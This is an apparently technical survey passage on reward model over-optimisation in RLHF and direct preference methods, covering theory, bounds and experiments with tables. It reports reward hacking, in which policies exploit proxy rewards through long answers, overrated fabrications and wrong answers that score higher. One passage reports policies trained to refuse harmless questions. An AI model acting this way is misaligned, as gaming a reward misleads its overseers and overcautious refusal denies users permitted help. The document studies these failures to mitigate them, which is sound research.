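Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. These are the win rates at the end of training, with standard errors over three seeds.

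| Passes over the data | χPO, weight 0.05 | DPO, weight 0.05 | χPO, weight 0.005 | DPO, weight 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

With a weight of 0.05 and one pass, which they describe as the standard setting for DPO, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the noise. But χPO tolerates long training and a weak penalty much better. Part of this advantage comes from how the two are compared, because χPO adds a χ² penalty to DPO's KL penalty, so the same weight holds its policy closer to the reference. A comparison at equal distance from the reference policy would be more informative. The experiment also doesn't test the version with a separate reward model.

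#### What the bound requires

The χ² penalty removes the exponential dependence on R/τ but leaves the factor e^(2R), which comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. This factor does not appear explicitly in Wu and colleagues' theorem because they restrict rewards to between 0 and 1.

With C_π* = 2, log(M/δ) = 10 and 100,000 comparisons, and ignoring the unstated universal constant, the regret bound is about 0.10 when rewards span one unit and 1.5 when they span two. When they span three, so that people choose the best response over the worst 95% of the time, the bound is 17, which is too large to be informative. The theorem is useful for showing how regret depends on coverage, but not for working out how many comparisons to collect.

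The theorem also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not sufficient when preference probabilities are arbitrary. Wu and colleagues' result for such preferences does not contradict this, because it measures a penalised shortfall and relies on the exponential limit to cover every policy that could be optimal.

For a well-specified model, over-optimisation is therefore partly due to the algorithm. If the data cover a good policy, a better penalty can find one nearly as good, but if they cover only mediocre policies, they lack the information needed to find a good one.

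### Clipped penalties and finite samples

Developers estimate the KL penalty from sampled responses. A few samples can have extreme log ratios, so training code often clips each log ratio to between −c and c. The objective that a developer then measures uses the fitted reward and the clipped penalty. Tang and colleagues bound the gap between this objective and the one with the true reward and the exact penalty. A mediocre policy can have a small gap, so this doesn't bound regret. For rewards between 0 and 1, m prompts and k responses per prompt, the gap is at most the sum of three terms.

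- **Sampling:** (1 + 2τc) · [√(log(4/δ)/(2m)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2mk))]
- **Reward shift:** √(C_π L)
- **Clipping:** τ times the average amount that clipping removes from the log ratio

With 31,000 prompts, one response each, τ = 0.05, c = 10 and 95% confidence, the sampling term is 0.03. If 1% of responses have a log ratio of 15, clipping adds 0.0025, however many prompts there are. The reward shift is the largest term: if the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the shift is 0.29 for a policy with the coverage of best-of-16. For a policy with the coverage of best-of-1,000, it is 2.2, which is more than the whole range of the rewards.

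A lower c reduces the sampling term and increases the clipping term. Tang and colleagues show that the best threshold clips a fixed share of responses, about 3% with these numbers. For policies chosen using the same prompts, they add a complexity penalty to the sampling term. If the policy is chosen from a fixed list of checkpoints, this penalty depends on the logarithm of the number of checkpoints.

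Nobody can compute the reward shift term from comparisons alone, because L depends on the true reward. Tang and colleagues also define L without removing the offset f(x), so their L might be large even if every reward difference within a prompt were exact. But their result doesn't assume that the reward model has the right form.

### Rewards that correlate with the true reward

Another approach makes no assumption about how the fitted reward was obtained. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy's. One of their examples is a traffic simulator, in which average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally.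 A reward model that predicts well on responses like its training data is also a correlated proxy.

A high correlation between the fitted and true rewards gives only weak protection when the fitted reward is optimised. In the fabrication example, the correlation is 0.96 over reference responses, yet choosing the response with the highest fitted reward out of 1,000 lowers the true reward below the reference policy's average.

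Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a lower bound on the improvement in true reward for a given ρ. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let g be the average fitted reward of the new policy. Then

improvement ≥ ρ g − √(1 − ρ²) · √(C_π − 1 − g²)

The true reward is ρ times the fitted reward plus a part uncorrelated with it. The second term is the largest loss that the uncorrelated part could cause. This again favours a χ² penalty, and Laidlaw and colleagues propose one whose weight is proportional to √(1 − ρ²). They apply it to the states a policy visits as well as its actions, which makes no difference when a language model gives a single response to a prompt. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF, it generally preserved more true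 reward than a KL penalty did.

The bound is very conservative. When the fitted reward is the true reward plus an independent normal error of the same variance, ρ is 0.71. For best-of-N selection, the guaranteed improvement peaks at 0.39 standard deviations of the true reward, when N is 3 or 4, and becomes negative at N = 13. The actual improvement at N = 13 is 1.18 standard deviations, and it keeps growing with N. The guarantee is lower because it has to hold for every true reward with that correlation, including those that are lowest on responses the reference policy rarely produces. A developer can't measure ρ directly, since that would require the true reward.

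## What experiments measure under increasing optimisation

To find out when optimisation stops helping, researchers must measure the true reward repeatedly as the policy changes, which would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a fixed reward model and treated its score as the true reward. They used this gold model to label pairs of responses, then fitted smaller reward models, called proxies, to the labels. They optimised against the proxies and scored the resulting responses with the gold model. Many later experiments use the same design.

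### Curves that rise and fall

The gold model was InstructGPT's reward model. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 90,000 comparisons, with another 10,000 held out. In every comparison, the response with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, such labels imply infinite reward differences, so Gao and colleagues later rescaled each proxy to match the gold model's probabilities.

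The experiments optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, using best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning (PPO). Under both methods the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, which has an average gold reward of zero. Two formulas describe the gold reward as a function of d, each with its own constants α and β. Setting their derivatives to zero gives the peaks.

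| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-N selection reaches its highest gold reward, 1.25, at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or N of about 1,400. At d = 5, the gold reward has fallen back to its starting value.

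Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes to the policy.

Independent normal errors would slow the rise in gold reward but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the training data. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers even when short ones would have been better.

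### Model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies allowed a higher peak. For best-of-N selection, both α and β changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted all proxy sizes, while β fell as the proxy grew.

Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. After 2,000 comparisons, the held-out loss averaged across sizes was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for a coin flip. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.684, but a single pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above about 2,000, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula relating α and β to the number of comparisons.

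Policy size mattered less. A policy with six billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than the smaller one and gained less from optimisation. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N selection did for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward. A safe KL divergence for one method is therefore a poor guide for the other.

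Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In a separate set of runs, at a given KL divergence, adding a penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. It only made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping the training early would. This is consistent with the guarantees for penalised policies, because they depend on how much the response probabilities have changed, which early stopping also limits. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

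### The same shape without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that performance also rises and then falls under DPO and similar methods, even though these have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different losses, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL penalty. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

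Under weak penalties, most runs did best after a quarter of a pass over the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Correcting for the length of the summaries changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their best-of-N formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The experiment therefore confirms the overall shape but doesn't show which of the two formulas is better.

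Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to responses missing from the data. Suppose the possible responses are y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the data contain only two comparisons, one won by y₁ over y₂ and the other by y₂ over y₁. The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the probabilities of y₁ and y₂, so a policy that gives each of them 50% has the same loss as one that gives nearly everything to y₃ and splits the rest equally. These comparisons would leave the score of y₃ undetermined in a separate reward model, but in DPO they leave the policy itself undetermined. On a small artificial task with a single comparison, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

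### A limit set by data and divergence

The limit that Aouad and colleagues place on the gain from n comparisons has a second part, which depends on divergence. As before, true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation s, and a share q of responses suits a given prompt. If a policy may move at most a KL divergence of K from a reference policy chosen without knowledge of the rewards, its expected gain is at most

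s √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2qn)))

They prove the two parts separately. The part with K follows from the earlier result that no policy's penalised reward can exceed τ log Z, where Z is the reference policy's average of exp(r/τ). If rewards are measured from their mean, Z is exp(s²/(2τ²)) for normal rewards, so

gain ≤ τK + s²/(2τ)

This inequality holds for every τ, and its right-hand side is smallest at τ = s/√(2K), where it equals s√(2K). Best-of-1,000 selection with an exact reward model comes close to this limit. Its KL divergence is 5.9, so the limit is 3.44s, and the actual gain is 3.24s.

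For the part with n, only the compared responses matter, because choosing any other gains nothing on average. There are at most 2n of them, and at most 2qn suit the prompt on average. Let G be the highest reward among these, measured from the mean, or zero if none is above the mean. The expected gain is at most E[G], and for any t > 0

exp(t E[G]) ≤ E[exp(tG)] ≤ 1 + 2qn exp(t²s²/2) ≤ (1 + 2qn) exp(t²s²/2)

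The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the exponential of the largest reward by the sum of all the exponentials. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[G] ≤ log(1 + 2qn)/t + ts²/2

The best choice of t gives s√(2 log(1 + 2qn)). The argument does not depend on how a method turns the comparisons into a policy, so the limit applies to every method, including maximum likelihood.

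To get near the limit with n comparisons, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about √(2n) responses once and rank the responses by their number of wins. A million comparisons cover about 1,414 responses. If q = 1, K is large and the labels are exact, the best of these responses has an expected reward of about 3.3s, while the limit is 5.4s. As n grows, the ratio of the limit to this expected reward approaches √2. The expected reward grows at the same rate with noisy Bradley–Terry labels, because each response is in many comparisons and the noise averages out.

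The formula suggests setting the divergence budget K near log(qn), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one adds risk without raising the limit. But nobody knows q for a real dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2qn) is 13.3 if q = 1, which corresponds to best-of-N with N of about 1.6 million, and 6.4 if q = 0.001, which corresponds to N of about 1,600.

### Testing the formula with a 70B gold model

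Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on n with a 70-billion-parameter gold model from Nvidia's Nemotron series. They took 1,000 prompts that users had sent to a public comparison site and had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 600 responses to each. This gave 300 separate pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons in all. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained for one pass over the data.

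The experiment varied the number of comparisons, n, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest dataset therefore had only two prompts, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts.

The evaluation used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. It recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any N up to 8,192. The KL-penalised optimum was calculated by reweighting the same responses, without training a policy. Some proxies were trained on noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the exact labels.

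Aouad and colleagues fitted curves of the form a + b·f(n) to each set of ten proxies. The table gives the share of variance (R²) that each choice of f explains in four of their ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log n | log n | √n | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
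| 4B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gain clearly grows much more slowly than √n. It is much less certain whether it grows as √log n or as log n, because between 600 and 300,000 comparisons √log n departs from a straight line in log n by at most about 4% of its total rise. Statistical tests could not distinguish the two for the smallest proxy, but favoured √log n for the larger proxies with exact labels.

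The fits provide little evidence about the theory's assumptions. For each of the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores were not quite normally distributed, with a longer tail of low scores. The independence assumption is a bigger problem. None of the responses to the new prompts had appeared in any comparison, so if rewards were independent, the comparisons would provide no information about these responses and the gain would be zero. Aouad and colleagues describe q as a stylised measure of how well the data generalise across prompts, but their model doesn't explain how this generalisation happens.

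### Slow growth and the 1/√n error

With q = 1, doubling the number of comparisons from one million to two million raises the data term by about 2%, from 5.39s to 5.51s. In a correct linear model, the same doubling cuts the typical error in the weights by 29%. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how responses are related.

When rewards are independent, each comparison gives information about only two responses. More data help by adding candidates, but the maximum of a set of normal variables grows very slowly with the size of the set. In a linear model, every comparison improves the estimates of the same d weights, which also score responses that nobody has compared. If the compared pairs cover every direction, the regret is at most of order 1/√n. The result for independent rewards describes how high the gain can go as the set of known responses grows,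 while the linear result describes how quickly a policy approaches a fixed maximum.

A neural reward model shares information between responses, so its gain should eventually level off for a fixed set of responses. Aouad and colleagues fitted no curve that levels off. If the gain followed √log n exactly, a curve approaching a maximum as 1/√n would fit at their ten values of n with an R² of 0.89, and one approaching a maximum as n^(−0.1) would reach 0.998. Their data therefore suggest that the proxies improve more slowly than 1/√n over this range, but can't show that the gain grows without limit.

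### Held-out accuracy as a predictor

Developers usually choose between reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues expected two proxies with equal held-out loss to withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. But Rafailov and colleagues later found almost no relationship for DPO and SLiC between how accurately a policy's implied reward classified preferences and how good the policy's summaries were. They found a weak relationship for IPO, which disappeared when they compared models of the same size.

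*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason. Suppose a policy splits its probability equally between two responses, and the fitted reward of one is higher by Δ. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds between them is then Δ/4. A reward model with Δ = 0.01 ranks the pair as accurately as one with Δ = 1, but its gradient is a hundred times smaller. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as v^(−1/3) when v is small, where v is the variance of the fitted reward over the initial policy's responses.

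In their experiment, another published reward model supplied both the labels and the gold reward. They trained five proxies, each on a different mix of the policy's own responses and responses from a standard dataset. They also built an artificial reward that ranked responses in the same order as the gold reward but with smaller differences between typical responses. All rewards were on a common scale.

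| Reward used to train the policy | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, dataset's responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold order, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes, one proxy raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward did. After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses, and 0.94 with the average of the two. These correlations come from very few reward functions and describe only the start of training, and the artificial compressed reward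 contributes to the negative correlation with accuracy. Over longer runs, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

Low variance does no harm in best-of-N selection, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Benchmark results are consistent with this distinction. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models with higher benchmark accuracy gave larger best-of-N gains on programming and mathematics, where a program or a known answer can be used to check the result. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), some reward models whose training prompts or base models did not match the policy's did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N selection but lagged in PPO. Among six reward models that did match, benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but the PPO-trained policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.4.

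Testing a reward model's internal features may better predict the quality of the aligned language model. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests whether these features capture six separate aspects of preference, and reports that the results correlate strongly with the aligned models' quality.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) trained policies with different reward models and had people compare the policies on a crowdsourced platform. Among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse policies. This correlation covers only a narrow range of scores, so accuracy may still help rule out poor reward models.

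### More accurate judges and worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language models that read two stories and state which is better, instead of scoring each one. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, and its verdicts were used to label the data for judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One group of these judges learned to give the verdict directly by minimising cross-entropy, so they were maximum likelihood fits. The other group wrote out reasoning first and was trained with reinforcement learning.

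The reasoning judges had higher held-out accuracy at every size. But policies trained on preferences from the direct judges reached a higher peak gold rating than those trained on preferences from the reasoning judges in seven of eight matched settings. In five of those, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. These intervals do not account for variation between training runs.

Even among versions of a single judge, the most accurate was not the best for training a policy. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced a better policy. The judge's size was a better guide to policy quality than its accuracy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, a direct judge with 14 billion parameters gave better results than one with 4 billion.

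It is unclear why the direct judges did better. The two groups differed in training method as well as in whether they wrote out their reasoning. The gold model was also a direct judge from the same Qwen3 family, so its scores may agree with the direct judges' scores where human ratings would not.

### What a gold model cannot show

Raychev and colleagues checked for this by asking a larger Qwen3 model to compare stories from the two groups of policies. On the usual Elo scale, the gold ratings implied that the policies trained with direct judges would win about 69% of comparisons in one setting and 82% in another. They won 17 of 40 comparisons in the first and 25 of 40 in the second, or 52.5% overall, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%. No people judged the stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the higher-rated policy had the same opening line. A judge that sees only two stories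 at a time can't detect that repetition.

In the experiment, the gold model's scores count as the truth even when they are wrong. Gao and colleagues print the best-of-N answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10 the answer was a sponge, which is correct, and the gold score was 0.48. With N = 30,000 it was a wrong answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles, but the gold score was 0.55, so the experiment counts the extra optimisation as an improvement.

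An experiment can't detect over-optimisation of errors that the proxy and gold model share. If both overrate long responses, a policy that writes longer ones raises both scores, and the increase looks like a real improvement. Shared errors are likely because the proxy learns from the gold model's labels and often has a similar architecture. Two reward models can also disagree. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies that refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a second one penalised them. A second model can therefore expose some errors, but it can't establish on its own which score is right.

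A gold model that gives each response one score also removes some of the difficulties of human data. Its preferences never form cycles, and its labels contain no disagreement between groups of raters. Gao and colleagues note that their setup also leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the measured fall in gold reward includes only the proxy's failure to match them.

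## Cautious estimates, other losses and new comparisons

Over-optimisation appears in the regret bound as the amount by which the reward model overestimates the chosen policy's reward. A developer can remove this term by scoring each policy with the lowest reward consistent with the comparisons, an approach statisticians call pessimism.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues work out the method when the linear reward model is correct. Let φ_π be the average feature vector of policy π's responses. Let ε be the paper's bound on the root-mean-square error over the compared pairs, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

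1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood, and keep every θ for which √[(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂)] ≤ ε. This confidence set is an ellipsoid around θ̂, and it is longest in the directions in which the compared pairs hardly differed.
2. For each policy, find the lowest value of θ·(φ_π − v) in the set, where v is a fixed reference vector.
3. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the lowest value in closed form:

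lowest value of π = θ̂·(φ_π − v) − ε √[(φ_π − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ_π − v)]

This is the ordinary estimate minus a deduction that grows with the uncertainty about π. If Σ is not invertible, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to it.

To bound the regret, split it into three brackets as before, with the lowest value in place of the fitted reward Ĵ. The last bracket is the overestimate at the chosen policy. It can't be positive when θ* is in the confidence set, because the lowest value in the set is then no higher than the true one. The middle bracket can't be positive either, because the chosen policy has the highest lowest value. Only the underestimate at the best policy π* remains, and it is at most twice the deduction:

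regret ≤ 2ε √[(φ_π* − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ_π* − v)]

The comparisons therefore need to cover only one good policy. The same argument works with any other policy in place of π*, so the method competes with every policy the data cover well.

The example in which people compare the decisive pair once shows the difference. Suppose n = 10,000, the worse response won that comparison, ε = 5/√n = 0.05 and v = 0.

| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Deduction | Lowest reward |
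|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −0.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 | −3.5 |
| a₂ | −1 | 1.4 | 5.0 | −3.6 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Maximum likelihood picks a₁ and pessimism picks a₄, the best response. With only 100 comparisons, the deduction for a₄ would be 0.5, and pessimism would pick a₃ instead, with a regret of 0.1.

### The reference vector

Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so a deduction for the absolute value of a policy can be far too large. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison between them has the feature difference (0, 1), which contains no information about the first weight. The square root in the deduction for the first response grows without limit as λ shrinks if v = 0, but is at most 1 if v = (1, 0).

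They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v, but this rule fails in their example of the decisive pair. The most common response there is a₂, which appears in every comparison. Relative to a₂, the lowest value is 0.05 for a₁, −6.4 for a₃ and −6.3 for a₄. Pessimism therefore picks a₁ and loses 1 compared with a₄. It would pick a₁ even if the single comparison had gone the right way, because one judgement is too little evidence for choosing anything other than a₁ or a₂. The theorem still holds, but its bound is 10. The comparisons need to connect v well to a good policy, and they may not do so for the most common feature vector.

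### Optimality and its limits

No method can do much better than pessimistic maximum likelihood in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues consider all problems in which the square root in the regret bound, with v = 0, is at most Λ. With more than six features and large enough n, every method has regret of at least order Λ√(d/n) on some problem in this class. Pessimistic maximum likelihood matches this rate, apart from the constant 1/γ, which grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

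The deduction can be very large when there are many features. If two responses to a prompt differ as much as a typical compared pair, the square root is about √d. The radius ε has to be at least about 2√(d/n), so the deduction is about 2d/√n. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, that is 26 units of reward, or 64 times the standard error of the difference. Reducing it to 1 would take 67 million comparisons. Averaging over many prompts can help, because the method penalises only the uncertainty about the average feature vector.

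Pessimism also does not correct for a wrong model. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a curved reward, 1,000 comparisons gave an interval from 3.7 to 5.3 for a long response whose true reward was −3. A cautious developer who used the lower end, 3.7, would still prefer the long response to a short one with a reward of 0.

For a neural network, the confidence set has no simple form. Zhu and colleagues suggest heuristic approximations and regard the KL penalty in InstructGPT as one way to keep the policy where the data are informative.

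### An adversarial reward that becomes an imitation loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the sharp boundary of the confidence set with a price. An imaginary adversary may choose any reward function r in the family, but pays for it with the cross-entropy loss L(r) on the comparisons. The value of a policy π is

min over r of { η [E_π(r) − E_base(r) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r) }

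where η sets how much the adversary cares about lowering the policy's reward. The baseline policy has the same role as v. The best policy is the one with the highest value.

Searching over policies and rewards together looks impractical for a language model, but the problem simplifies in three steps.

1. If the family of rewards is convex, the order of the two searches doesn't matter, so one can find the best policy for each r first.
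2. That policy is the KL-penalised optimum π_r, and r equals τ log(π_r/π_ref) + τ log Z.
3. Substituting this into the bracket cancels the terms with Z and leaves −τ E_base[log(π_r/π_ref)].

The reference policy doesn't depend on r, so the remaining task is to minimise

DPO loss + ητ · E_base[−log π(y | x)]

The added term is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues use the dataset's preferred responses as the baseline, so their method, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), is DPO plus supervised fine-tuning on those responses.

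The example has three responses and one comparison, in which the best response beat the second. DPO again leaves the probability of the uncompared response undetermined, whereas RPO's imitation term gives all the probability to the winner. This protects against unseen responses but not against noisy labels, because RPO would have given the second response a probability of 100% if it had won by chance.

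The guarantee again requires coverage of only one good policy, and it assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the true reward is in the family. Let R be the range of the rewards and C the coverage coefficient. Here C is the largest possible ratio between a candidate reward's average error in comparing that policy with the baseline and its root-mean-square error on the data. With η and τ set to suitable multiples of 1/√n, the regret against a policy π is at most

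[√6 (1 + e^R)² (C² + 1) √log(M/δ) + 4 KL(π ‖ π_ref)] / (4√n)

where M measures the size of the reward family. With C = 2, log(M/δ) = 10, a KL divergence of 3 and 100,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.43 for R = 1 and 2.2 for R = 2. The second figure exceeds the whole range of the rewards. The exchange of the two searches also needs a convex family, which a linear reward with a convex set of weights provides but a neural network of fixed size generally doesn't.

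Liu and colleagues trained two chat models of about seven billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, and changed only the loss.

| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in direct comparison, judged by GPT-4 | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 wins against GPT-4, corrected for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

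All the differences favour RPO, but they are small. The direct comparisons used 150 prompts per model, so their standard error is about four percentage points. Liu and colleagues also report that the preferred responses in the training data kept a much higher probability under RPO. This is weaker evidence against over-optimisation than it seems, because the imitation term directly rewards giving those responses a high probability.

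### Ensembles

An ensemble replaces the confidence set with several separately trained reward models. The policy then maximises their average or lowest score. Gao and colleagues' results suggest using larger reward models instead, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that this is not always feasible, because reward models are usually built from extensively pretrained language models.

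Averaging an ensemble of reward models helps less when its members make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, the true reward and the error are both standard normal, and the policy picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses. The best response has a true reward of 3.24 on average.

| Reward models averaged | True reward of the winner, independent errors | True reward of the winner, half of the error variance shared |
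|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 2.96 | 2.56 |
| 100 | 3.22 | 2.64 |

With shared errors, most of the possible gain comes from the first few members, and no number of further members removes the shared part.

Taking the lowest score has the same weakness. Suppose one response in 1,000 is a convincing fabrication, and each of five reward models overrates half of the fabrications. If their mistakes are independent, all five overrate the same 1 in 32 fabrications, and a search through 1,000 responses has a 3% chance of finding a fabrication that all five overrate. If they all overrate the same half, the chance is 39%, the same as for a single model.

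Reward models that share the same wrong form will also share errors. If five developers each fitted the straight line for length to their own 1,000 comparisons, their scores for the long response would cluster around 4.5, and the lowest would be about 4.0 on average, although the true reward is −3. The spread of an ensemble measures how much the fit varies between training runs or datasets, so it can't reveal an error that every fit makes. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

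Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, combined reward models from successive rounds of labelling. With 70 million parameters per model, averaging their scores gave no significant gain over the newest model alone. They note that averaging also brought limited improvement in the 2023 paper. With 160 million parameters, taking either the average or the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round both came close to the performance of a single model fitted to all the comparisons.

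### Distilling a family of reward models

In reward distillation, the policy learns from a reward model's scores without reinforcement learning. Training minimises the squared error between the reward difference the policy implies for each pair of responses and the difference in the reward model's scores. DPO trained on a single label per pair can keep increasing the implied difference without limit, whereas distillation gives it a finite target. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues proposed the method in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), along with a cautious version that uses a family of reward models.

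For a reward r with KL-penalised optimum π_r, the largest possible gain over the reference policy, after subtracting the penalty, is exactly τ KL(π_ref ‖ π_r). If the family of rewards is convex, the cautious policy is therefore whichever of these optima is closest to the reference policy. Suppose τ is 1, the reference policy is indifferent between two responses, and the family contains every reward difference between them from 1 to 3. The cautious policy then gives the better response a probability of 73%, whereas the optimum for the highest difference would give it 95%. If the family also contains negative differences, the cautious policy is the reference policy. The guarantee depends on the family containing a reward close to the true one.

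### Whether cross-entropy is the right loss

Pessimism keeps the maximum likelihood fit and changes how the policy uses it, whereas *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes changing the loss. It shows that many losses from ordinary classification can train a policy directly on comparisons. If m is the winner's implied reward minus the loser's, the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), gives DPO, and the squared loss, (m − 1)², gives IPO.

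Estimates from the two losses converge to different values. If a share p of people prefer the first response, the logistic loss is lowest at a reward difference of ln[p/(1 − p)] and the squared loss at 2p − 1.

| Share preferring the first response | Logistic loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 |

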